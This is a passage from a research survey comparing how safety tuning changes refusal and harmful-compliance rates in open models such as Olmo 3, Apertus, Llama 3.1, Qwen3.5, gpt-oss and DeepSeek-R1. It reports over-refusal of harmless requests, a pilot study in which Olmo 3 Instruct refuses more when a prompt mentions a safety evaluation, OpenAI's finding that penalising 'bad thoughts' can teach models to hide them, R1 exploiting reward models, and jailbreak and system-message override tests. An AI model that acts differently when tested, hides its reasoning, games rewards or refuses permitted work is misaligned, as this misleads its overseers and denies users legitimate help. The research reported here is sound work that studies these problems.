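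Instruct got better at handling HarmBench's mostly plain requests and worse at handling disguised ones. Its score on StrongReject, which grades how harmful a reply is, fell by about five points, so its replies to disguised requests became somewhat more harmful. StrongReject is also more independent evidence than WildJailbreak, because Ai2 kept it out of development, whereas the group behind Tülu 3 helped create WildJailbreak's training data, its test set and the WildGuard classifier.

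The last two tests provide little evidence about refusals, because BBQ measures bias and WMDP measures dangerous knowledge. Both final models got more than half of the WMDP questions right, compared with a quarter for random guessing, so tuning didn't remove this knowledge. Both models scored 99.9 or 100 on ToxiGen at every stage.

Most of these changes do not show up in Ai2's overall safety score, which averages six tests. For Instruct 7B, it was 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end. WildJailbreak enters this average as the mean of its two scores, and that mean stayed between 83.5 and 84.5 throughout. During DPO, the overall score rose slightly while the model's refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell by 8 points.

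### Why Instruct and Think moved in opposite directions

The models' starting points partly explain this. After SFT, Instruct refused about one in eight of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so training that rewarded helpful answers could remove many needless refusals. Think refused almost no harmless prompts and fewer than a quarter of the harmful ones, so it could not become much more permissive without answering nearly everything.

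The preference data probably explains much of Instruct's fall. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Ai2 calls this method delta learning because the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. Since the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, a refusal became the rejected answer if the smaller model refused a disguised harmful request and the larger one helped with it.

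This could have happened often, since Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode refused only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. Nobody has reported how many of the preferred answers to the safety prompts were refusals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Another 125,000 pairs came from a judge model, GPT-4.1, which used the same kind of scoring prompts as Tülu 3. In Tülu 3, the judge rated helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not safety. A clear refusal of a harmful request could easily score badly on the first two.

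Tülu 3 showed a similar pattern with different preference data. Between SFT and DPO, its 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 on Do-Anything-Now but rose from 90.4 to 92.4 on XSTest. Lu and colleagues also saw refusals fall during DPO in much smaller models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that Olmo 3 7B became more than twice as likely to agree with users' mistakes after DPO. Training only on the delta-learning pairs increased this agreement more than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. DPO therefore seems to have made the model more accommodating in general, though no experiment has directly linked the drop in refusals to the rise in agreement.

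Delta learning didn't have this effect on Think. Think's DPO used only delta-learning pairs, and Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode refused just 12.6% of the harmful prompts. Even so, Think 7B's refusals rose slightly during DPO and Think 32B's stayed level. One likely reason is that Ai2 trained Think much more gently at this stage. For the 7B models, Think's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about a twelfth of Instruct's. Think also used 150,000 pairs, compared with Instruct's 260,000.

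Most of Think's rise came from reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence comes from the 32B model, which Ai2 first trained for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300 on the same data. Its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and its refusals of harmless prompts rose from one to about 19 out of 250. The overall safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although Ettinger and colleagues describe most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged by the longer run.

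Surprisingly, reinforcement learning did this without a safety dataset. Some of its chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which contains harmful requests, and a judge model compared the replies with reference answers. If some of those reference answers were refusals, the training rewarded the model for refusing. Longer practice at reasoning may also have helped the model recognize disguised harmful requests. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

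Reinforcement learning didn't lower refusals consistently in Instruct either. It raised them by 9 points in the 32B model and lowered them by 3 points in the 7B model. The largest drop in both sizes came during DPO, which lowered refusals by 8 points in the 7B model and 32 points in the 32B model. Someone who wants to tune Olmo 3 further and keep its refusals would benefit from comparing the SFT checkpoint with the final one and checking new preference data for pairs in which the refusal is the rejected response.

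### The same request as a test and as real use

All these scores come from tests, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026) ran a pilot study of this in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, using the Olmo 3 7B base model and its Instruct version. They took 20 requests, ranging from malware to a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, and worded each in two ways. They gave each wording three alternative opening lines, which described it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, for a total of 840 replies per model.

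A judge model then labelled the replies without seeing the opening line.

| | Evaluation | Real use | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, base model | 25.7% | 36.4% | 25.7% |
| Refusals, Instruct | 59.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Change after tuning, in points | +33.6 | +18.6 | +21.8 |
| Harmful compliance, base model | 26.1% | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| Harmful compliance, Instruct | 3.6% | 7.1% | 6.4% |

Tuning raised refusals under all three descriptions, and raised them most when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. The base model refused most often when the prompt mentioned a live user. The Instruct model refused most often when it mentioned an evaluation, and complied with harmful requests half as often in that case as when it mentioned a live user.

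The sample is too small to support many firm conclusions. Instruct's 4-point difference in refusals between evaluation and real use could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), while the 12-point difference between evaluation and neutral is less likely to be (p = 0.007). The harmful compliance rates of 3.6% and 7.1% correspond to 10 and 20 replies, and a single request produced 29 of Instruct's 48 harmful replies across all three descriptions. Burnat and Davidson plan a study with 480 requests but estimate that even that many would be too few to confirm a 4-point difference in refusals.

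The refusal figures may also partly measure how often the model produced nothing. About half of Instruct's replies to the more harmful requests were empty, and the judge was instructed to count empty replies as refusals. In a further 35% to 45% of all its replies, Instruct continued the prompt instead of answering it. This is odd for a chat model and may mean that something was wrong with the prompt format. Burnat and Davidson say they can't rule out an effect of the chat template.

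The wording of the evaluation line is another weakness, because the word "safety" might make a model more careful even if it doesn't treat the prompt as a test. A second judge model, Llama Guard 3, also found the fewest harmful replies from Instruct under evaluation, but the gap between evaluation and real use was only 2.5 points.

In the pilot, tuning raised Olmo 3's refusals by 34 points under evaluation and 19 in real use. Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 all refused more often in real use than under evaluation, by 7 to 20 points, although the differences between model families largely disappeared with the second judge. If these results held in a larger study, tests that a model can recognise would exaggerate the effect of tuning on Olmo 3. They could also rank models in the wrong order, by making Olmo 3 look more cautious than it is in use and the other models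 less cautious.

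## Apertus and four other model families: base and tuned versions compared

Developers choose their own safety tests, so Ai2's stage-by-stage scores for Olmo 3 are not directly comparable with Meta's results for Llama 3. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) applies one set of tests to five model families: Apertus, Apertus 1.5, Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. It scores the base and final versions of each and, for three families, the version after the developer's own SFT.

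All three authors work at ETH Zurich, which helps build Apertus, and contributed to Apertus 1.5. They have an interest in that model looking good, although it does badly on several of their tests. They also promote their own safety dataset, so their claims about how much it helps need the most scrutiny.

### Apertus and its charter

Apertus is a Swiss language model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, as Ai2 does with Olmo. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* presents the model as an open alternative to proprietary systems. According to Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons for the model, the first version came out on 2 September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Both versions come in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

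*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also describes the charter of eleven articles that the project trains its models to follow, and a survey of Swiss residents about it. For controversial topics, the project used a separate alignment procedure with a judge model.

Version 1.5 goes through more stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists SFT, more SFT on long texts, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DPO. The smaller model then gets a final stage based on the charter.

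For DPO, the Apertus developers took the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data, including its safety prompts, and discarded the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 new answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them for helpfulness alone, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers. The 70-billion-parameter model first trained on a fixed set of answers from 24 other models, which a judge had scored for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Neither judge scored safety, yet the average safety score rose during preference training by 3.9 points in the smaller model and 5.4 in the larger one. Perhaps the judges rated refusals of harmful requests as helpful. In Olmo 3's DPO, by contrast, something reduced refusals.

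The charter stage resembles Meta's context distillation for Llama 2-Chat. The model answers a prompt, and a judge model given the charter writes feedback on how to improve the answer. With this feedback added to the prompt, the model recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. Tokens that conflict with the feedback should become less likely. Training then teaches the model to give similar probabilities without the feedback.

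This stage used only 8,354 safety prompts and took two hours. The 70-billion-parameter model was released without it because the stage had made the model worse at mathematics in early trials. After the release, Xu and colleagues traced the problem to mismatched tokenizer settings. With those fixed, the stage improved the larger model's charter-following score by only 2.4%.

### Making safety data from templates

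Most safety data is in English, and translating it automatically is difficult because a well-aligned model often refuses to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid these refusals by removing the harmful part before translating.

One of their prompts asks for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, replaces the words that carry the harm with labelled slots for a target group, a harmful activity and a victim. What remains is a harmless sentence frame, which Gemma translates and paraphrases twice. A separate judge model checks the template and the translation. Gemma then fills the slots in three ways:

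- **General harmful content.** In German, one version calls on local football fans to harass the opposing referee.
- **Local harmful content.** Another calls on the Identitarian Movement, a far-right group, to harass "passport Germans", an insult for naturalised citizens. The names come from a list of groups, events and institutions that Gemma compiled for each language.
- **Harmless content.** The request keeps its shape but becomes safe to answer.

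Olmo 3 7B Instruct refused all five general versions of the German request and complied with the local one. This is only one example. When the wording around the slots stayed fixed, the two models tested complied with harmful requests about as often overall with local content as with general content, but the failures were often different ones. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of content, about 45% occurred only with local content.

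The harmful training prompts come from WildGuardMix, which Olmo 3 also uses. The method turned 2,500 of them into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and those derived from 500 of the originals were kept for testing. Another 200 prompts from HarmBench became about 216,000 test prompts in 60 languages. The prompts are less varied than these totals suggest, since they all derive from 2,700 English requests.

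Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample in 11 languages. They agreed with the label for 91% of the prompts labeled harmful but only 65% of those labeled harmless. They thought the label was wrong for 19% of the prompts labeled harmless, were unsure about 12% and skipped the rest. They often complained that a softened or fictional request still sounded harmful. A model that refuses a prompt labeled harmless may therefore be right, and the false refusal rates on this dataset are probably too high.

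### The five families by stage

The table gives each family's scores for the base model, the developer's SFT version where tested, and the final version. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Aya red-team set contains harmful requests, and PolyTox measures how often a model produces toxic text. Both cover several languages. OR-Bench is meant to contain only harmless requests. Lower scores are better in every column.

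| Model | Harmful Aya requests helped | Toxic text on PolyTox | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 12.2% → 1.7% → 0.7% | 45.9% → 7.8% → 4.7% | 2.1% → 81.7% → 82.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 0.4% → 1.5% → 0.5% | 7.9% → 12.1% → 7.8% | 3.6% → 3.6% → 83.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7% → 6.8% → 2.1% | 45.9% → 13.3% → 7.0% | 3.0% → 10.1% → 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8% → not tested → 0.8% | 48.2% → not tested → 4.4% | 2.1% → not tested → 4.6% |
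| Qwen3.5 | 1.5% → not tested → 0.3% | 45.7% → not tested → 3.8% | 27.9% → not tested → 79.8% |

On the Aya requests, the base models range from 0.4% to 19.8% and the final models from 0.3% to 2.1%. Tuning greatly narrowed the differences between families on harmful requests but, at least on OR-Bench, greatly widened them on harmless ones.

The first Apertus made most of its improvement during SFT, as Tülu 3 did. Olmo 3's SFT cut toxic text by more than two thirds but didn't reduce harmful compliance on the Aya set. Language is probably the reason, since on MultiJail, another set of harmful requests, Olmo 3's SFT version helped with none of the English requests but an average of 8.3% of those in nine other languages.

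### Llama 3.1 and Apertus on harmless requests

After tuning, Llama 3.1 and the first Apertus are almost equally safe on the Aya set, at 0.8% and 0.7%, but Llama refuses 4.6% of the OR-Bench requests and Apertus 82.6%. Taken at face value, these refusal rates would make Apertus of little use for anything that sounds slightly risky, and Llama close to ideal.

OR-Bench itself is part of the problem. Neuwinger and colleagues used a judge model to check its prompts and found that about 20% are harmful and should be refused, so the best possible score is about 20% rather than zero. If that is right, Llama answered at least three quarters of the prompts it should have refused. Apertus still does badly, because even if it refused all 20 harmful prompts in every hundred, it also refused about 63 of the 80 harmless ones.

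Other tests of the final models give a very different picture. The last row uses the harmless English requests made from the HarmBench templates.

| Harmless requests refused | Apertus | Apertus 1.5 | Olmo 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 82.6% | 83.2% | 52.5% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| XSTest (250 requests) | 8.0% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 13.0% | 25.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
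| FORTRESS (500) | 3.0% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| CyberSecEval (750) | 0.3% | 24.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Made from templates | 20.8% | 33.0% | 10.3% | 6.4% | not reported |

Apertus refuses roughly two or three times as many harmless requests as Llama on most of these tests. The difference is eighteenfold only on OR-Bench. Different prompts or scoring could explain this, and until the cause is known, an OR-Bench score is a poor basis for choosing a model.

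Scoring alone can make a large difference to refusal rates. Under Kim and Kim's strict scoring, Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 4.4% in the table.

Apertus 1.5 is more worrying because it became more cautious on several tests after SFT. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 25% on JailbreakBench and from 15% to 25% on CyberSecEval, but barely changed on XSTest. The increase must come from reinforcement learning, DPO or the charter stage. The charter stage is an obvious candidate because it trained only on safety prompts, but it was very short. The developers have released the checkpoint after each of these stages, so anyone with enough computing power could test which one caused the increase.

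### Olmo 3 looks worse here than in Ai2's tests

In Ai2's own tests, the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct refused 2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 12% after SFT. But its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 10.1% after SFT to 52.5%.

Judging by most of the other scores, the later training stages seem to have made Olmo 3 less likely to refuse harmless requests, as Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 reported. OR-Bench is the exception. Between SFT and the final version, refusals fell from 10.4% to 3.2% on XSTest, from 19.2% to 9.0% on JailbreakBench and from 5.6% to 0.4% on FORTRESS. On harmless English requests made from WildGuardMix templates, they fell from 45.5% to 12.9%.

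Ai2's 2% figure may still make Olmo 3 look better than it is, because WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resemble the model's training data. The new template-made prompts don't come from Ai2, but many of their labels are disputed, so the true rate for unfamiliar requests could be anywhere between 2% and the rate on those prompts.

### Base models that already score low

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude from the stage scores that models acquire safety largely through instruction tuning, and that base models are permissive and toxic and almost never refuse. These conclusions fit the first Apertus and Llama 3.1 but not Apertus 1.5 or Qwen3.5.

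The Apertus 1.5 base model helped with only 0.4% of the Aya requests, slightly less than the final version, and produced toxic text about a sixth as often as the other base models. It also refused 30% of XSTest's harmless questions and 32% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, so it refuses often and without distinguishing much between harmful and harmless requests. Tuning made it far less likely to refuse the harmless XSTest questions, and the final version also refused somewhat fewer of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

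The developers made the newer Apertus base model by continuing to pretrain the first one on another 4 trillion tokens. The first base model showed none of the newer one's caution, which suggests that the caution came from something in the added text, such as chatbot conversations or instruction data with refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Qwen3.5's base model is a cleaner example. It helped with 1.5% of the Aya requests and none of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and refused only 3% of the harmless XSTest questions. On MultiJail, its harmful compliance rate outside English was 1.0%, compared with 0.9% for the final version. These results left little room for tuning to improve them. Yet the base model produced toxic text 45.7% of the time, about as often as the other base models, and tuning cut this to 3.8%. Evidently, a model that learns to decline harmful requests in pretraining can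 still continue toxic passages.

Many base-model replies cannot be scored because they ramble until the length limit or never address the request. On JailbreakBench's harmless requests, fewer than half of the replies from the base versions of Apertus, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 were usable, so their 0% refusal rates are meaningless. The WildGuardMix comparison for the first Apertus is even more misleading, because the judge could score fewer than 30 base-model replies in at least one of the languages or prompt types behind the base figure. The base model appears to help with 3.1% of harmful requests and the final version with 10.5%, which would mean tuning more than tripled the rate. The problem is smaller for Apertus 1.5, but 10% to 35% of its base model's replies to the template-made prompts were unusable, so those results also call for caution.

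### Safety in English and in other languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested larger and newer open models. The table lists the harmful compliance rate for the 200 original English HarmBench prompts, the same rate for the template-made versions in other languages, and the false refusal rate for the harmless versions.

| Final model | Original English | Translated, general content | Translated, local content | Harmless requests refused |
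|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo 3.1 32B refused or safely answered every original English prompt but helped with 13.7% of the translated ones. The templates don't explain the difference, because it helped with only 0.2% of the English prompts made from them. It ranks last in a multilingual test, though it would tie with gpt-oss-20b in an English one.

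The rate varies by language, from 2.4% in French and 3.0% in Chinese to 25.8% in Albanian. For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, it is highest in languages such as Korean (38.6%) and Slovak (35.0%) and lowest in Welsh (4.1%) and Armenian (5.4%). The Welsh rate is probably low because the model writes Welsh too poorly to produce anything very harmful. The risk may be greatest in languages that a model writes well but that are rare in its safety data.

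Olmo 3 7B also refuses fewer harmless requests in other languages. In English, it helped with 1.3% of the harmful template-made requests and refused 10.3% of the harmless ones. Averaged over all 60 languages, these rates were 21.5% and 2.7%. Outside English, the model seems to become less likely to refuse requests of both kinds, rather than less able to tell them apart.

Llama 3.3 70B did worst in English, and an earlier study found the same for some other models. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, a test with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave safe replies to 97.2% of the English prompts and to between 98.8% and 99.4% in the other four languages. The study tested about 40 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions, and found that instruction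 tuning improved safety and that model size mattered less.

Averages like these can hide large gaps between languages. On prompts about tax crime, Llama 3 8B gave safe replies 68% of the time in Italian but 93% to 99% in German, Spanish and French. M-ALERT doesn't measure false refusals. All five of its languages are also widely used online, which may be why it found no gap like Olmo's.

Disguising the requests changes the ranking again. Neuwinger and colleagues placed some of the local-content requests inside texts designed to get past refusals. Apertus 1.5 8B helped with 24.6% of these, up from about 2% of the plain requests. Qwen3.5-27B helped with fewer than 0.1%, but it also refused 31.1% of harmless requests disguised the same way. By contrast, the first Apertus 8B helped with 31.8% of the disguised harmful requests and refused 5.3% of the harmless ones.

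All the scores for prompts made from templates come from one judge model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. To check it, the researchers had two other models relabel 5,000 replies from versions of Apertus and Llama 3.1. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 for harmless requests. For harmful requests, it was 0.40 with one judge and 0.46 with the other, mainly because the original judge is stricter and counts even partly compliant replies as harmful.

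The exact harmful compliance rates are therefore uncertain. The direction of the language gap is more reliable. In three cases, the original judge scored a model as worse in translation. One of the other judges gave the same result in all three, and the second did in two. But this check didn't include Olmo, which has the largest gap. The original judge also belongs to the same family as gpt-oss-20b and may score it too leniently.

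### The same safety data in each family

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained four of the final models further on their own data. About a quarter of the SFT mix was safety data made from templates, which paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The rest was general instruction data.

For the DPO stage that followed, each model wrote its own answers. If a model sometimes refused a harmless request, the researchers used its helpful answer as the preferred one and its refusal as the rejected one. If it never refused, they used a system instruction to produce a refusal and used that as the rejected answer. Harmful requests produced few pairs because the models rarely complied with them after SFT. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs trained the model to answer harmless requests, and the other 5,088 trained it to refuse harmful ones.

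Each cell gives the score of the final model as its developer released it, then after the added SFT, then after the added DPO. The first two columns are averages over the 60 languages of the HarmBench prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
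| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 45.6% → 38.4% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

Both Apertus models improved on harmful and harmless requests. Llama became much safer, and its false refusal rate on the template-made prompts barely changed. Olmo 3 now helps with far fewer harmful requests, but it had the worst side effect, refusing about seven times as many harmless ones. The same data can evidently work well for one model and make another too cautious, depending on how often the model refused before.

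The second column is a favourable test, because its prompts come from the same kind of templates as the training data. On OR-Bench, which doesn't use those templates, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of that increase may be an improvement, because OR-Bench includes harmful prompts that a model should refuse. Every model also lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics, a serious loss for a general-purpose assistant. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data was partly responsible.

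Qwen3.5 received a shorter treatment, in which its base model was trained on the safety data alone, without DPO. It then helped with 0.5% of the Aya requests instead of 1.5%, and its toxic text fell from 45.7% to 2.7%. Its refusals on OR-Bench rose from 27.9% to 37.8%.

The gains carried over to 16 languages missing from the training data, where Apertus's harmful compliance rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In the languages it had trained on, the rate fell from 10.2% to 1.1%. There were exceptions, such as Olmo 3's rate in Amharic, which rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though Amharic was in the training data.

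The researchers applied the same SFT and DPO to the Apertus base model and to the finished assistant, and the results differed little. The retrained base model helped with 1.5% of the harmful requests and refused 7.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.4% and 6.3% for the retrained assistant. After a large enough round of new training, the developers' own safety tuning had almost no visible effect on these two rates.

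## Reasoning models: gpt-oss, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations

Turning an assistant into a reasoning model also takes a large round of new training, usually on mathematics, code and science, and developers don't always include safety data. As a result, some open reasoning models are less safe than comparable ordinary assistants. OpenAI, by contrast, trains its reasoning models to consider its safety policies before answering.

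### What changes when a model reasons first

An ordinary chat model starts its answer at once, so its first few words often settle whether it helps or refuses. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then the answer. If x is the request, z the reasoning and y the answer, the probability of producing both is

$$\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

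A reasoning model's answer depends on its reasoning as well as the request. If the reasoning about the scam email includes "this is fraud against elderly people", the model will probably refuse. If the reasoning starts by planning a convincing subject line, the model will probably write the email. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in DeepSeek's R1, which refused when its reasoning concluded that a request was unsafe, but not when the reasoning judged the request acceptable or never considered whether it was safe.

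The reasoning can itself be harmful, too. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B's reasoning sets out detailed ways to evade drug detection, and the model then refuses to explain them in its answer. A hosted service can hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. On most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, R1 models' reasoning was less safe than their final answers.

### Deliberative alignment in gpt-oss

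OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered hazardous text, especially about biology, out of the pretraining data. In post-training, it taught the models to refuse through deliberative alignment, a method it had developed for its hosted o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

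1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes prompts sorted by safety category and adds the written policy for that category to the system message. A reasoning model then writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model that has the policy filters the results.
3. It removes the policy from the prompt and uses SFT to train the model on both the reasoning and the answer.
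4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, with a reward model that has access to the policies.

In the scam example, the reasoning might note that the policy forbids help with fraud but allows advice on avoiding it. The answer would then be a refusal with a list of warning signs. Because the reasoning cites the policy, SFT teaches the model both the rule and how to apply it.

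The third step resembles Meta's context distillation, but Llama 2-Chat learned only the resulting answers. RLHF and Constitutional AI can also start from written rules, but they use the rules only to label answers, so the model has to infer them from many examples. OpenAI argues that this wastes data and makes the boundary between harmful and harmless requests less accurate. It reports that o1, the first model in the series, resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests.

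OpenAI says it put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of the gpt-oss models. This presumably refers to reinforcement learning, since the SFT step trains on reasoning directly. In earlier research, the company found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" could teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway. Leaving the reasoning alone makes it more useful for monitoring, but it can then contain text that breaks OpenAI's policies, so the company warns developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

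### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by their source. System messages have the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, the assistant's own messages and the output of tools. OpenAI trained the models on examples where these sources conflict, teaching them to follow the one with higher priority.

In a hosted service, the host would normally write the system message, and a company building an application would write the developer message. A school could use the developer message to keep a homework helper off certain topics, and a pupil shouldn't be able to lift the restriction by asking. The ranking can therefore protect a service built on gpt-oss from its users. But someone who runs a private copy writes all the messages, so the ranking can't protect anyone from that person.

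### gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's hosted models

On OpenAI's standard test of forbidden content, both gpt-oss models, o4-mini and GPT-4o scored at least 94% in every category, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. The first four rows of the table come from a newer test with harder, longer conversations that are closer to real use. The other rows measure resistance to known jailbreaks and to users who try to override the system message. Each figure is the share of replies that passed.

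| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Harassment and threats | 83.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% | not reported |
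| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% | not reported |
| Following the system message over the user | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% | not reported |

On the newer test, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than o4-mini in nine of eleven categories, tied in one and scored lower in one. So an open model can have built-in safety close to that of a hosted model from the same company. Still, almost a third of gpt-oss-120b's replies about non-violent illicit behaviour broke OpenAI's policy.

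The gpt-oss models were clearly worse than o4-mini at following the system message when a user tried to override it. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. This is a drawback for an open model, because system message rules are the easiest safeguard for a small developer to add.

These scores all count a refusal as safe, so they do not penalise needless refusals. gpt-oss-20b refused nearly a third of the harmless requests in Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual test.

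In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI concluded that even after hostile retraining, gpt-oss was less capable than the company's hosted model o3 in biology and cybersecurity and did not substantially advance what open models could do.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusals

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still trained models to choose between complying and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this approach can fail when the user's intent is unclear. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model refused the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise.

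Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply and not the apparent intent of the request. During SFT, the model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here s is a safety score and h is a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and h also gives credit for useful alternatives. As an invented example, suppose a scam email has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with advice on spotting scams has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Under Llama 2-Chat's rule, helpfulness didn't count on prompts with a safety tag, so a bare refusal could earn as much as one with useful advice.

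Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of their training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

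Human reviewers who didn't have OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of the others. They found the safe-completion replies more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. These reviewers could disagree with OpenAI about what is safe, so their ratings are better evidence than the scores from OpenAI's own graders.

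OpenAI used safe-completions for GPT-5, a hosted model. The gpt-oss model card, published six days before the safe-completions paper, instead describes using deliberative alignment to teach refusals. Yuan and colleagues also point to Anthropic's hosted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained with a different signal to prefer more helpful replies among those that complied with policy.

### DeepSeek's own safety evaluation of R1

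The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek scored the reasoning as well as the answer. It used reward models for safety and helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because the model learned to exploit them when it was trained with them for longer.

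DeepSeek then tested R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, with GPT-4o as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary assistant built on the same base model as R1. DeepSeek also combined the questions with a collection of jailbreaks. It tested each model with and without the filter it runs around its hosted service. This filter looks for keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review any conversation that contains them.

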